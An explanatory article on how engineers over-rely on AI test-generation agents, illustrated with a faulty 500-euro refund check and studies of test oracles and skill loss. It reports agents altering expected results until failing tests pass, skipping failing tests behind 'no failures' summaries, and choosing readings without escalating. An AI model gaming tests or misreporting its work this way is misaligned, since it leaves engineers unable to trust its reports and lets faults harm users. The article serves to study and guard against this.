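# Overreliance on AI test-generation agents: how engineers lose control of test design and how to keep it

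## What a tester decides and what a test agent takes over

Engineers over-rely on AI test-generation agents when they accept tests, or reports about tests, that a reasonable check would have shown to be wrong or unsupported. Software testing means running a program under chosen conditions and comparing what it does with what it should do. AI systems now write such tests, run them and rewrite them when they fail, so the engineer's work shifts from designing tests to supervising software that designs them. Engineers can then lose cognitive control, meaning their own view of what to test and why, which they need to judge the system's proposals.

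### The parts of a test

A unit test checks the smallest piece of a program that an engineer can test separately, often a single function. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (Chu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a review of 178 publications, divides such a test into a prefix and an oracle. The prefix prepares the inputs and calls the function, and the oracle holds the expected result. For a function that returns the larger of two numbers, the prefix might supply 3 and 7, and the oracle would check that the answer is 7. This check is usually an assertion, a line of code that makes the test fail when the actual result differs from the expected one. Tests of whole applications have larger versions of the same parts. The input may be a series of clicks, and the setup may require a database in a known state.

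Consider a shop with a simple requirement: refunds of 500 euros or more need a manager's approval. The programmer got the comparison slightly wrong.

```
def needs_approval(amount):
    if amount > 500:
        return True
    return False
```

A refund of exactly 500 euros goes out without approval, and every other amount gets the right treatment. A test at 700 euros that expects approval passes. So does a test at 200 euros that expects none. Only a test at exactly 500 can expose the fault, and only if its author takes the expected result from the requirement:

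```
def test_refund_of_exactly_500():
    assert needs_approval(500) == True
```

This test fails, as it should. If someone changes `True` to `False`, the test passes, but the suite (the collection of tests) now requires the faulty behavior. Whoever later corrects the comparison will see a test fail and may suspect the correction.

### The decisions behind it

Someone had to think of 500. *(Over)Reliance on Test Agents in AI-Assisted Software Testing* (Enoiu, 2026) describes testing as problem-solving in which people interpret requirements, infer risks, set goals and judge results, with the test script as only one product of that work. For the refund test, the work consists of five decisions.

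The test goal is what the test is meant to find out. Here the engineer wants to know whether approval starts at the limit in the requirement. Another engineer might want to check that next week's changes don't alter today's behaviour, which is the aim of regression testing. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-Based Test Generation* that what a passing test means depends on its goal. A regression test that records the program's current answer at 500 euros passes even if that answer breaks the refund rule.

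The tester then chooses a technique for finding inputs. Boundary value analysis selects values at and next to a limit, in this case 499, 500 and 501 euros. It would not lead to a customer who splits a 600-euro refund into two of 300, so a tester who worries about that needs another technique. The technique guides the choice of inputs, but the tester still needs judgement because nobody can try every amount with every customer and order. The expected result needs its own source, such as the written requirement or a person who knows the rule.

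The last decision is when to stop, and engineers often use two measures to make it. Coverage is the share of code lines or branches that a test suite executes. The tests at 200 and 700 euros together execute every line and both branches of the refund function, so they reach full coverage even though the fault is still there. Mutation testing makes small changes to the code, such as replacing `>` with `>=`, and counts how many make at least one test fail. The tests at 200 and 700 euros still pass after that replacement, which shows that no test checks the limit itself.

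### From generators to agents

Tools that automate part of this work predate today's language models. Search-based generators such as EvoSuite for Java and Pynguin for Python start with a set of candidate tests and evolve it, keeping those that score better on a numerical objective, typically branch coverage. Symbolic execution collects the conditions along a path through the code and uses a solver to find inputs that satisfy them. For the refund function, it would find one amount above 500 and one of 500 or less. Large programs can have too many paths to explore them all. As Chu and colleagues note, coverage-based objectives do not directly encode what a program is for. Neither method has access to the refund rule, so the engineer still had to decide what should happen at 500 euros.

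Large language models can propose an answer to that question too. In one-off prompting, a developer pastes a function into a chat window and asks for tests. The tests may have sensible inputs and readable assertions, but they may also call functions that do not exist or assert the wrong result. The developer has to copy them into the project by hand, which *Testing with AI Agents* (Yoshimoto, Fujita and colleagues, 2026) treats as the main difference between prompting and agents. Copying is tedious, but it means the developer sees every error message. Vendors promote agents as a way to avoid that tedium. *Supercharge Your Test Coverage with GitHub Copilot Testing for .NET* (Barlow, 2025) distinguishes Microsoft's new tool from "a one-off prompt" because it generates, builds and runs the tests itself.

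Enoiu defines a test agent as autonomous or semi-autonomous software within a testing workflow that can do the following:

- observe changes in the system under test and its environment;
- maintain explicit testing goals;
- generate, select or execute tests;
- interact with people or other agents;
- produce evidence that bears on assurance, the case for trusting the software.

An engineer can read an ordinary automated test once and know what it does, because its inputs and expected result are fixed. A test agent, however, may regenerate a test after the engineer has read it.

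Few products in use meet every item on that list. Most studies examine general coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a language model in a loop with tools. The system carries out the model's actions and feeds the results back to it until the task counts as complete. A coding agent told to "add tests" may have no explicit testing goal beyond those two words, but it still pursues a testing task with some autonomy, so it is a test agent in the broad sense.

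### The agent's cycle

The agent begins the cycle by reading. In the refund case, it opens the file with `needs_approval` and perhaps the code that calls it. Whether it also sees the requirement depends on what the engineer provides. Playwright, a tool for automated browser tests, ships with three test agents. The first, the planner, explores the running application and accepts a requirements document as an optional input. Without that document, the agent may be able to learn the refund rule only from the application's behaviour.

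An agent may not even read all the relevant code. Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, had Codex write tests for 225 open-source projects, three times each, and examined the records of all 675 runs. In 15.3% of the runs, the agent left relevant source code unread or chose not to test something it could have tested. The figure covers one agent with one model and depends on the researchers' interpretation of the records.

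Next the agent chooses a goal. A request such as "write tests for the refund module" names neither the limit nor the rule. Microsoft calls such requests vague prompts because they "leave most decisions to the agent". Microsoft (2026) reported in July that its improved testing agent completed 140 of 152 benchmark tasks, against 120 for standard Copilot with the same model, and that the biggest gains came on vague prompts. The benchmark is Microsoft's own, and completing a task does not show that the agent tested what the engineer needed to know. *Test existing code with AI*, the official guide for Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, leaves that decision to the user, who must "identify which behavior matters", but the agent improved most on prompts where the user had not done so.

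The next step is writing the tests. Playwright's planner produces a test plan in plain language, with steps and expected results. In its sample plan for a to-do list, the user types "Buy groceries" and presses Enter, after which the item should appear unchecked and the counter should show one item left. A second agent, the generator, turns the plan into code and checks the assertions against the live application as it writes. This is fairly harmless for a to-do list, but a plan based on exploring the shop could contain the line "refund 500 euros; expected result: the refund completes", and the live check would confirm it because the faulty application does complete the refund.

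The agent then runs its tests. Microsoft (2026) describes a loop in which Copilot builds the tests, runs them, tries to fix failures and reruns them until the developer has "a stable starting point". This shows whether the tests pass, but doesn't necessarily show how much of the code they test. Pasternak and colleagues found no attempt to measure coverage in 55.7% of the Codex runs.

A good test is most at risk when an agent repairs it. Suppose the agent did write the test at 500 euros with approval as the expected result, and the test fails. As Liang and colleagues observe, the fault could lie in the test, the code, the environment or the reading of the requirement. An agent that is trying to make the suite pass can do so by changing `True` to `False`. Playwright's third agent, the healer, replays the failing steps, patches the test and reruns it until it passes or a limit stops the loop.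 If the healer concludes that the application is broken, it marks the test as skipped, and later runs pass over it. In the shop's case, the agent would have found the fault, but nobody would learn of it without reading the list of skipped tests. In 11.1% of the Codex runs, the agent kept a failure in the expected results, sometimes after recognising the behaviour as erroneous.

The agent ends with a summary, in which the engineer might read that twelve refund tests pass with full coverage. By then the agent has made all five decisions, and the summary may include none of them. Microsoft says the user keeps full control to review, accept or discard the suggestions, which is true in the sense that nothing prevents a review. Before it finishes, Microsoft's July version also looks for weak assertions, checks that every requested scenario has a matching test and considers small code changes that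 ought to make the tests fail. The scenario check helps only if the engineer asked about 500 euros. Considering small code changes could well lead the agent to add a test at 500, but a test that wrongly expects no approval there would satisfy this code-change check as well as a correct one, since both give a different result when `>` becomes `>=`.

### How common agent-written tests are

In the largest recent count, Milanese and colleagues compared 114,134 pull requests (code changes submitted for review) from 391 Java projects, all merged between January 2025 and April 2026. After adjusting for size, they found that in a typical project, 55.0% of the pull requests with agent involvement changed test code, against 45.8% of those without detectable involvement. Agent-supported pull requests added tests more often and modified or deleted existing ones less often. The researchers could not tell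 whether the agent or the developer wrote a given test, and they counted agent work that left no trace as human. In ten TypeScript projects that Yoshimoto and colleagues chose for their heavy AI test activity, AI wrote 16.4% of the commits that added tests. Professional testers seem more hesitant. In a survey of 64 practitioners reported in *Generative AI in Software Testing* (Dasanayake et al., 2026), 25.0% used generative AI in testing regularly and another 28.1% had experimented with it, mostly as a support tool.

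### Accepting too much and rejecting too much

A tester can rely on an agent too much or too little. The table shows both errors for a proposed test of the refund function at exactly 500 euros.

| | The engineer accepts the test | The engineer rejects the test |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound output:** the test expects approval | Warranted acceptance. The test fails and exposes the fault. | Needless rejection. The engineer takes the failure for the agent's mistake and deletes the test. |
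| **Faulty output:** the test expects no approval | Overreliance, if a reasonable check would have revealed the error. The test passes and protects the fault. | Warranted rejection. The engineer corrects the expected result. |

Both errors leave the shop paying out 500-euro refunds without approval. Accepting a wrong test counts as overreliance only if a reasonable check would have caught the mistake, and here a glance at the requirement would have been enough. If the company had never decided whether the rule covers a refund of exactly 500 euros, the engineer could have accepted the wrong test after every reasonable check, and the fault would lie in the requirement.

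The table sorts outcomes, and a good outcome can come from luck. If 90 of an agent's 100 proposed tests are sound, an engineer who accepts all of them unread makes 10 errors, while one who rejects them all makes 90. Blind acceptance produces fewer errors, and will produce fewer still as agents improve, but each of those errors does more harm, so the count alone does not show which policy is better. Rejecting a sound test wastes a useful test, which someone may write again. A faulty test in the suite keeps passing at every run, and colleagues who were not there when it was added will read it as evidence that the refund rule works.

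Enoiu deals only with overreliance and names twelve forms of it, from accepting the agent's test goal to trusting how it later maintains old tests, but concedes that the list still lacks evidence from case studies. Automation bias, which means using an automated suggestion instead of finding and weighing information oneself, pushes engineers towards the same error. To tell a sound test from a faulty one, engineers need a standard that did not come from the agent. For the refund function, they need to know what should happen at 500 euros before they read the proposed test.

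## Choosing what to test before the agent does

An engineer who knows the refund rule can correct a wrong test at 500 euros. If the agent never proposes a test at 500, there is nothing to correct, and the engineer has to notice the gap. Enoiu describes this as an agency problem, in which engineers give up control over the decisions behind their tests. The worry can be laid out as an argument:

1. The value of a test depends on its goal and on the technique behind its inputs.
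2. A test agent delivers tests with both already chosen.
3. Judging a finished choice differs from making one, because the proposal anchors the reviewer, meaning that it pulls later judgements towards itself.
4. A reviewer without an independent view cannot notice the tests that are missing.
5. Control over what gets tested therefore passes to the agent, even when the engineer reads every test.

This conclusion is about control of test design, and a test suite may still be good if the agent chose its goals. Someone could accept every step of the argument and think the benefits of using the agent outweigh the loss of control.

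### Where test goals come from

Most testers would agree that a test is only as useful as its goal, but researchers know much less about how people arrive at goals. *Towards a Model of Testers' Cognitive Processes* (Enoiu, Tukseferi and Feldt, 2020) describes test design as a problem-solving cycle in which the tester identifies a goal, defines it, reviews what they already know, forms a strategy, organises the work, monitors progress and evaluates the result. Some goals are given to the tester, as when a manager asks for tests that cover every branch of the refund code. Others have to be discovered, as when someone who knows how shops lose money suspects that customers might split their refunds.

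The model also separates well-defined goals from ill-defined ones. Branch coverage is well defined, since a tester can tell when every branch has run. Finding faults is ill defined, because a tester can't know in advance what to do in each case or tell when the last fault has been found. An agent that works in a loop needs a stopping condition, so it may well work toward a well-defined goal, such as a set of passing tests, when the engineer's actual goal is ill defined. This is an inference from how the loop works, as the 2020 paper predates such agents.

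To try out the model, Enoiu and colleagues asked five master's students with training in testing to think aloud while they tested a 129-line Java program that scores bowling games. The students spent about 12% of their time identifying and defining goals. They spent another 39% going over their knowledge, planning an approach and organising information, and only 5% writing down test data and expected outputs. Five students and one small program are too few to show whether these proportions hold for other testers, and the researchers sorted the students' remarks into categories from the model they were testing. But if writing is such a small part of the work, an agent that makes testing much faster must be taking over some of the thinking. Enoiu adds that testers rely on rules of thumb tied to their context, which automated approaches rarely capture. He cites later research, including his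 2023 study of testers' routines with Gay, Esber and Feldt.

### Who has the idea and who writes the code

The request determines whether the agent also chooses the goal. An engineer who asks for "a test that a refund of exactly 500 euros waits for approval" keeps both the goal and the technique and hands over only the writing. One small study suggests that people seldom work this way.

In *How Students Use Generative AI for Software Testing*, Ardic, Le Dilavrec and Zaidman (2025) observed 12 undergraduates who had passed a testing course. Each student wrote unit tests for two short text-handling methods and could use ChatGPT as they liked. The researchers classified the work by who supplied the idea for a test and who implemented it. The table shows which strategy dominated in each of the 24 assignments, except for five in which none did.

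| | ChatGPT wrote the code | The student wrote the code |
|---|---|---|
| **ChatGPT had the idea** | 10 assignments | 1 assignment |
| **The student had the idea** | 1 assignment | 7 assignments |

Students who let ChatGPT write the code mostly let it choose the tests as well. In nine of the ten assignments where ChatGPT did both, the student asked for a complete suite in one prompt. Nine students made such a request at least once, though six of them said they could have done the tasks without any outside help. In the interviews, students said they felt less ownership of tests they had not written, and Ardic and colleagues report that this made them more inclined to accept the output uncritically.

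The sessions took place between December 2023 and May 2024, when the free browser version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5. The students had to copy and paste to use it, but in many cases they still let it choose the goal. Leaving that choice to an agent takes even less effort.

### The pull of a finished proposal

Psychologists found long ago that an initial figure or proposal affects later judgements even when people have reason to move away from it, an effect called anchoring. Enoiu cites his 2024 survey and experiment with Cusmaru and Malm to support the view that testing practice is subject to both anchoring and confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

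The closest data on language models are about programming in general. Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, watched seven students and seven professional developers work on their own projects for an hour each. They divided the sessions into 2,013 actions and labelled each one with any cognitive bias they saw in it. They saw at least one bias in 56.4% of the 808 actions that involved a language model, and in about 44% of the rest.

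An action labelled as biased was not necessarily a mistake. Zhou and colleagues found that developers later undid, redid or discarded 29.8% of the biased actions involving a model and 29.5% of all actions involving a model, so the label barely helped predict whether the work would last. The exception was "fixation", the category that includes anchoring, in which developers hold on to an initial assumption after the evidence has turned against it. Developers reversed 43.4% of the 76 fixation actions involving a model. One participant pasted in ChatGPT's code for reading a file and got an error because the file path was wrong. She blamed the environment and kept duplicating the same block.

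In that example, the developer was anchored to her own explanation of the error as much as to ChatGPT's code. The study puts both kinds of anchoring in one category, so it supports the claim that anchoring creates extra work for developers, but doesn't show how often they were anchored to the model's proposal.

In *Cognitive Surrender* (2026), the software engineer Addy Osmani reports on three experiments by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave with 1,372 participants. When the AI was wrong, participants accepted its answer 73% of the time, and having access to it raised their confidence. Osmani thinks the order matters, because someone who hasn't formed a view before seeing the AI's answer has nothing to compare it with. None of these studies gave testers an agent's list of tests and measured what they then failed to add, so the third step of the argument is plausible for test design but lacks direct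 evidence.

### Two objections

The fourth step, that a reviewer without an independent view *cannot* notice missing tests, is too strong. A reviewer can read the agent's tests first and then go through the requirement line by line, checking which test covers each line. The standard then comes from the requirement, so the engineer need not have formed one beforehand. The anchoring evidence suggests only that reviewers will find this harder and may be quicker to decide a list is complete.

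Engineers can delegate test design to an agent without losing control of it, as long as someone decides independently of the agent what the tests are for. Test managers delegate this way every day. They give testers a goal and can ask whether the tests meet it. When the agent gets only a vague prompt, however, the goal comes from the agent, and the person responsible for the suite learns about it from the finished tests, if at all. A team that writes its test goals into the ticket before anyone starts the agent can check the tests against those goals, as a test manager would.

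Agents may also choose better goals than people do, and the student study gives this some support. Ardic and colleagues found that ChatGPT's test ideas were generally sound and that most of the corrections concerned wrong expected results. Their two tasks came from a 2021 study in which Aniche, Treude and Zaidman watched professional developers test without generative AI. In mutation testing, test suites from six of those developers caught an average of 79% of the changes, while the students' suites caught 89%.

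ChatGPT may not explain the difference. The three students who wrote almost every assertion themselves also averaged 89%, although they sometimes took ideas from ChatGPT. The groups also worked under different conditions, and no strategy produced clearly better suites than another. The tasks may have been too easy to separate the strategies, since 17 of the 24 suites got exactly the same mutation score as the tests that ship with the software library. The evidence on experienced engineers is older and less favorable to automation. Enoiu cites a 2022 review he co-wrote, which reports that automated generation is often more efficient than manual test design but less effective at finding naturally occurring faults. That review predates today's agents.

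How well an agent chooses what to test depends largely on whether the knowledge it needs is written down. The documentation of a short text-handling method contains nearly everything a tester needs, so an agent may well match or outperform a person at choosing tests for it. But if a shop lost money last year to split refunds and nobody wrote it down, the agent lacks the information it needs to choose that test.

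### Twelve modes of overreliance

Engineers can accept other things too readily besides goals. The table lists the twelve modes of overreliance that Enoiu names. The middle column paraphrases his descriptions, and the right-hand column applies each mode to the refund rule.

| Mode | What the engineer accepts without enough scrutiny | Example from the refund suite |
|---|---|---|
| Test goal | The goal the agent selected | The tests record today's behaviour, though the engineer wanted to know whether the rule holds. |
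| Test strategy | The technique the agent chose | The tests try many single amounts and no split refunds. |
| Claim | What a test supposedly demonstrates | A test at 700 euros has the name "verifies the approval limit". |
| Reason | A plausible reason for the test's existence | "Large refunds are risky" justifies a fifth test above 500 euros. |
| Evidence | Logs, coverage or summaries of doubtful relevance | Tests at 200 and 700 euros reach full coverage. |
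| Test argument | A coherent rationale with an unexamined link between evidence and claim | "Both branches ran, so the limit is right." |
| Test execution | A summary in place of the individual results | "No failures", while the test at 500 euros was skipped. |
| Oracle | Expected results with weak support | The test expects no approval at 500 euros because the code requires none. |
| Delegation | Another agent's handling of a subtask | A second agent was to check partial refunds and tried only one. |
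| Regeneration | New versions of tests as equal or better | The rewritten suite has lost its test at 500 euros. |
| Escalation | The assumption that the agent will ask for help when it should | The requirement is ambiguous, and the agent picks a reading without asking. |
| Maintenance | Updated tests as faithful to their original purpose | The limit drops to 400 euros, and the agent edits the old boundary test until it passes. |

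The list is a working taxonomy drawn from theory and Enoiu's perspective, and until case studies test it, nobody can say which modes are common or which do the most damage. The modes also overlap. An engineer who trusts the test called "verifies the approval limit" has accepted a claim, and has also accepted weak evidence if the agent's report cites that test. The list is therefore more useful for raising questions in a review than for counting errors by mode.

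### The wrong goal and the wrong technique

Suppose the engineer asks for tests of the refund module, and the agent takes its goal from the code. It sets out to check that `needs_approval` returns the right value for each amount. It tests 499, 500 and 501 euros, expects approval from 500 upwards, and so finds the faulty comparison. The engineer fixes the code and all tests pass. But the shop's bulk-refund page for recalled products never calls `needs_approval`, so a refund of 2,000 euros still goes out without a manager's approval.

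This is goal overreliance, because the requirement applied to refunds and the agent's goal applied to only one function. Reading the tests more carefully would not help, since every test is correct. The engineer has to ask what the suite was meant to find out, preferably as a question to which the tests could show the answer is no. For example, asking "Does every refund of 500 euros or more wait for a manager, whichever page it starts from?" would lead the engineer to check the bulk-refund page.

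Goal overreliance often shows in the test names and in how the engineer explains the suite. The test names repeat function names and never mention a rule or a customer. The engineer may be unable to say what the suite is for without opening it. When asked why a certain case is missing, the engineer answers that the agent did not suggest it.

Strategy overreliance can occur even when the goal is right. The engineer has asked whether large refunds always wait for a manager, and the agent uses boundary value analysis, a sensible technique for finding faults in a comparison. But every test it produces contains only one refund. Testing two refunds of 300 euros for the same order requires a technique that works with sequences of events, such as tests that follow an order through several refunds and check the total. To find out whether an employee can approve a refund they issued themselves, a tester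 might draw up a table that combines amounts with the roles of the people involved.

The engineer can quickly check a suite by looking at what varies from test to test. If the twelve refund tests differ only in the amount, they cannot reveal a fault that depends on the order of events or on who pressed the button. The engineer can then decide whether such faults matter. Sometimes they don't, and the agent's technique was enough.

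### Keeping the ability to choose

These checks depend on the engineer being able to think of a better question or another technique. Regular use of AI might weaken that ability, or prevent newcomers from acquiring it. The most direct experiment with developers had them learn to program with an unfamiliar library, not design tests.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 developers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two coding tasks with Trio. Half, chosen at random, had access to a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could produce the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on the concepts they had just used, with questions on debugging, reading code and the ideas behind the library.

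The group with AI scored lower on the quiz and was not significantly faster at the tasks. Anthropic, the AI company where the study was done, gives average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without, a gap of 17 percentage points. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points. Either gap is substantial, at roughly three quarters of a standard deviation. The gap was largest on debugging questions, perhaps because the developers without AI had run into more errors and had to resolve them on their own.

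How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. From screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin identified six patterns:

| Way of using the assistant | Developers | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it generate code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code alone | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
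| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over the code | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Relied on it repeatedly to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The developers in the top three rows scored about as well as those who had no AI, or better. They got explanations from the assistant, either alongside code or instead of it. But the groups are tiny, and the developers chose their own way of working, so those who asked good questions might have learned more anyway. Anthropic therefore claims no causal link between pattern and score. The company also calls the participants mostly junior, although more than half reported at least seven years of coding experience.

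Studies outside programming have produced mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares the Trio experiment with a trial by Contractor and Reyes, in which access to an assistant raised participants' scores on a later test without AI by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The gain was concentrated among people who had used the assistant to explain concepts, and most of it remained after a week. In trials by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 participants, assistance harmed later performance without AI, mainly among those who had asked for solutions instead of hints. In both cases, people who asked for explanations or hints did better than those who asked for finished work.

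The Trio experiment measured what people failed to learn in one session, with a quiz a few minutes later, so it doesn't show that experienced testers forget how to choose a test goal. It suggests a risk for junior engineers, who may supervise an agent's tests without ever having designed many of their own. An agent probably makes this worse than a chat window does. Shen and Tamkin expect a greater loss because agent users no longer need to compose questions, and composing them may have helped people understand the task.

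### Three ways to draw up the list

A team can protect its choice of tests by deciding who lists the test ideas first. A test idea here is one line without code, such as "two refunds of 300 euros on one order".

The engineer lists test ideas before seeing anything from the agent. For the refund rule, the list might contain amounts around the limit, a split refund, the bulk-refund page and an employee who approves their own refund. The engineer then gives the agent the list and asks for additions. For any nontrivial task, Osmani recommends forming an expectation before reading the output. A developer surveyed by Zhou and colleagues likewise advised trying to solve a problem alone before turning to the model.

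The engineer can also anchor on this list. In the sessions that Zhou and colleagues observed, developers who kept the demanding work for themselves often stuck rigidly to their own approach. One asked ChatGPT for help with an error, dismissed the response and carried on with wrong assumptions. In the refund case, the agent might suggest a test at 499.996 euros, which the shop's payment system rounds up to 500. An engineer pleased with the list could dismiss this test as a curiosity.

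When the agent lists test ideas first, the engineer gets twenty in a minute, including zero, negative amounts, missing amounts and text in place of a number. A tired person might have left out half of these. The engineer deletes duplicates, rewords a few lines and approves the rest. Neither the agent nor the engineer brings up the split refund, and the list looks thorough because it is long.

The engineer and the agent each list test ideas from the same requirement without seeing the other's list. The engineer then compares the lists, focusing on ideas that appear on only one. If only the engineer listed the split refund and only the agent listed the rounding case, the engineer can see what each list missed and decide whether to test it. This independence is easy to lose, for instance when the agent can read the engineer's notes in the project folder or when the prompt hints at the engineer's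 ideas.

| Procedure | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Human list first | Some of the engineer's time, and enough knowledge to produce a useful list | The engineer defends the list and dismisses good additions. |
| Agent list first | Very little | The engineer edits what is there and misses what is absent. |
| Two independent lists | The time for a human list plus the work of comparing | Both lists share a blind spot, and their agreement looks like confirmation. |

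The engineer's list and the agent's list are likely to miss the same cases wherever both depend on the same text. If the requirement doesn't mention refunds in Swiss francs, the engineer and the agent may both leave them out. Asking someone else, perhaps from the finance department, would then be more useful than comparing the lists again.

None of the studies above compared these procedures, so the choice depends on how much harm a missing test could do. Two independent lists are worth the extra work for a rule that controls payments. Writing the first list by hand suits a junior engineer, who gets practice in choosing goals and can then ask the agent to explain whatever it adds. The agent's list is usually enough for a function that formats dates on an internal page.

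## Deciding what result is correct

After adding a test for a refund of exactly 500 euros, someone has to decide what the shop should do with that refund. Testers call this the oracle problem: judging whether a program's output is correct requires a source outside the program. A sorting function can be checked against the definition of sorted order, but the refund function depends on one sentence in the shop's rules, which nobody can work out from general knowledge of programming.

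A test can be too loose or too strict. Liang and colleagues give the example of a function that must return a sorted version of a list and leave the original unchanged. A test that checks only the returned list passes even if the function also reorders the original. A test that checks for a particular order of two equal items may fail a program that meets the requirement, but someone can at least investigate that failure.

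### How a test comes to confirm a fault

A model that has to test `needs_approval` reads the line `amount > 500`, works out that 500 gives `False`, and writes that down as the expected result:

```
def test_refund_at_limit_needs_no_approval():
    assert needs_approval(500) == False
```

The test passes, but its expected result did not come from the refund rule. When someone later corrects the comparison, the test will fail. Its name suggests that someone chose the old behavior deliberately, so a developer in a hurry may undo the correction.

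The trainer Gil Zilberfeld got the same result with a credit card check, which he describes in *Why AI Unit Tests Pass But Code Is Broken* (2026). A card marked 09/26 is valid until the end of September, but his function treated it as expired from the 2nd. One of the generated tests was for 16 September 2026, and it passed only if the function treated the card as expired.

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, trace such tests to two causes. The first is the oracle problem, in which a model that sees only faulty code may assume the code's behaviour is intended. The second is that generation tools usually keep only the tests that pass on the current code, and repair or discard the rest. Any test at 500 euros that is kept therefore expects the wrong result, even if the model's first guess was correct.

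The filter is older than language models. Generators such as EvoSuite write assertions that match whatever the program currently does, which assumes that the code is correct. Language models could in principle do better because they can also read requirements.

Charoosaei and colleagues measured how often generated tests accept faulty behavior as correct. They took 145 merged pull requests from three Python libraries (SciPy, Qiskit and pandas) and planted small faults in and around the changed functions. They kept only faults that the project's own tests missed and that some other test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, then wrote a test for each faulty version, with up to six turns to make it pass and cover the changed lines. The researchers ran each test on both the faulty code and the original.

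Depending on the library, 8.4% to 16.9% of the tests confirmed the fault, passing on the faulty code and failing on the original. Only 2.4% to 4.8% exposed it, failing on the faulty code and passing on the original. These tests were still failing when the turns ran out, so an ordinary tool would have discarded them. The rest had the same result on both versions. In one SciPy case, the planted fault made a function raise an error when called with its default settings, and the generated test expected that error. Between 37% and 57% of the fault-confirming tests expected an error of some kind, compared with 3% to 9% of the fault-exposing ones. When a test expects an error in ordinary use, a reviewer can therefore check whether the code is meant to raise it.

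Charoosaei and colleagues also carried the faults and their tests forward through each project's later pull requests. By the end, 83% to 91% of the fault-confirming tests still passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Nearly all the others dropped out because developers had rewritten the faulty code. The projects' own tests later caught the fault in 36% of cases for SciPy, but only 8% for pandas and 6% for Qiskit. The simulation had no users to report the bug and no developers looking for it, so it doesn't measure how long such a fault would last in practice, but it does show that ordinary development rarely corrects a wrong expected result.

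### Real bugs and the models that read them

Planted faults are often cruder than real ones. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, used real bugs from Defects4J, a public collection of faults in open-source Java projects and their fixes. They had 11 models write unit tests for 318 methods, once from the faulty version of each method and once from the corrected version.

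One of these methods should treat two pieces of text as equal when their contents match. The faulty version returned "not equal" when two different types of Java object held the same text. A model given this version wrote a test asserting that the two objects were unequal.

Zhao and colleagues also tried a remedy. They asked the model to write a docstring (a short comment explaining a method's purpose) that described what the faulty method should do. They then removed the method from the prompt and asked the model to write tests from the docstring. In a stronger version, the model first looked for logical mistakes and missing safeguards, then described the method as if someone had corrected them. The table gives averages across the models.

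| What the model saw when writing tests | Tests that confirmed the bug | Tests that exposed the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty method | 3.84% | 2.98% |
| Faulty method and docstring | 3.80% | 3.17% |
| Docstring only | 2.69% | 4.50% |
| Docstring only, written after a search for mistakes | 1.91% | 4.98% |
| Neither method nor docstring | 1.62% | 2.52% |
| Corrected method | 0.46% | 8.51% |

The percentages are low because most tests never trigger the bug. About 94% of the tests that passed on a faulty method also passed on the corrected one. Zhao and colleagues therefore reject an earlier measure by Huang and colleagues, which counted every test that passed on faulty code as misled.

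The bottom row is useful only as a comparison, since an engineer who had the corrected method would not need the tests to find the bug. Compared with that row, including the faulty code cut the share of bug-exposing tests to about a third and raised the share of bug-confirming tests eightfold. Adding a docstring barely helped when the faulty method was still included.

Models that wrote a larger share of bug-exposing tests from corrected code also tended to write a larger share of bug-confirming tests from faulty code (correlation 0.72). Zhao and colleagues suggest that better code comprehension makes a model easier to mislead. This is weak evidence about newer models, because the correlation rests on 13 configurations and the models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

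Liang and colleagues point out that a docstring written from faulty code still depends on that code. When Zhao and colleagues inspected docstrings from two models, 15% of the first model's repeated the bug and 62% described the correct behaviour. For the second model, the figures were 21% and 47%. If a Java method compares text, a model can use the method's name and Java's conventions to infer what it should do. Defects4J is also public, so some models may have been trained on the repairs. The refund function offers no such clues. A model asked to describe it would probably write "returns True for amounts above 500", and the fault would then look like a specification.

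### Writing tests before or after the code

Agents often write both the code and its tests, so they write the tests in a session that already contains the code. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) studied how this affects tests of small Python programs. They used five models and three public sets of programming tasks: HumanEval+ (164 tasks), MBPP (974 basic tasks) and BigCodeBench (1,140 harder tasks that use many software libraries). Each task has a written description, a correct solution and reference tests.

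The researchers first collected faulty programs by having each model solve each task ten times and keeping solutions that ran but gave at least one wrong output. They dropped any solution that failed more than half of the reference tests, since its fault would be too easy to find. If several remained for a task, they kept the one that failed the fewest. A fault counted as detected when a generated test failed on the faulty program and passed on the correct one.

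In the "agentic" workflow, the researchers gave the model the task, inserted the faulty program as its answer, and had it write tests in the same session. In the "test-driven" workflow, the model wrote tests in a fresh session that contained only the task description. These tests detected about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for the agentic workflow. A separate comparison used only fresh sessions, with and without the faulty program added to the description. The table shows how many percentage points lower each model's fault detection was with the program included.

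| Model | Loss when the prompt also contained the code | Loss when the model wrote tests after the code in one session |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.2 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18.2 | 17.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.9 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 10.7 | 7.9 |

All ten differences were statistically significant. The paper reports an average loss of 11.7 points for the right-hand column, but the five figures in that column average 12.7.

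Attaching the requirement to the request did little in this study, although many engineers would expect it to solve the problem. When the request also included the code, adding the task description improved detection by only 1.9 points on average, and the gain was not significant for any model. Asking the model to summarise the code first, reason step by step or question its own tests did not close the gap either.

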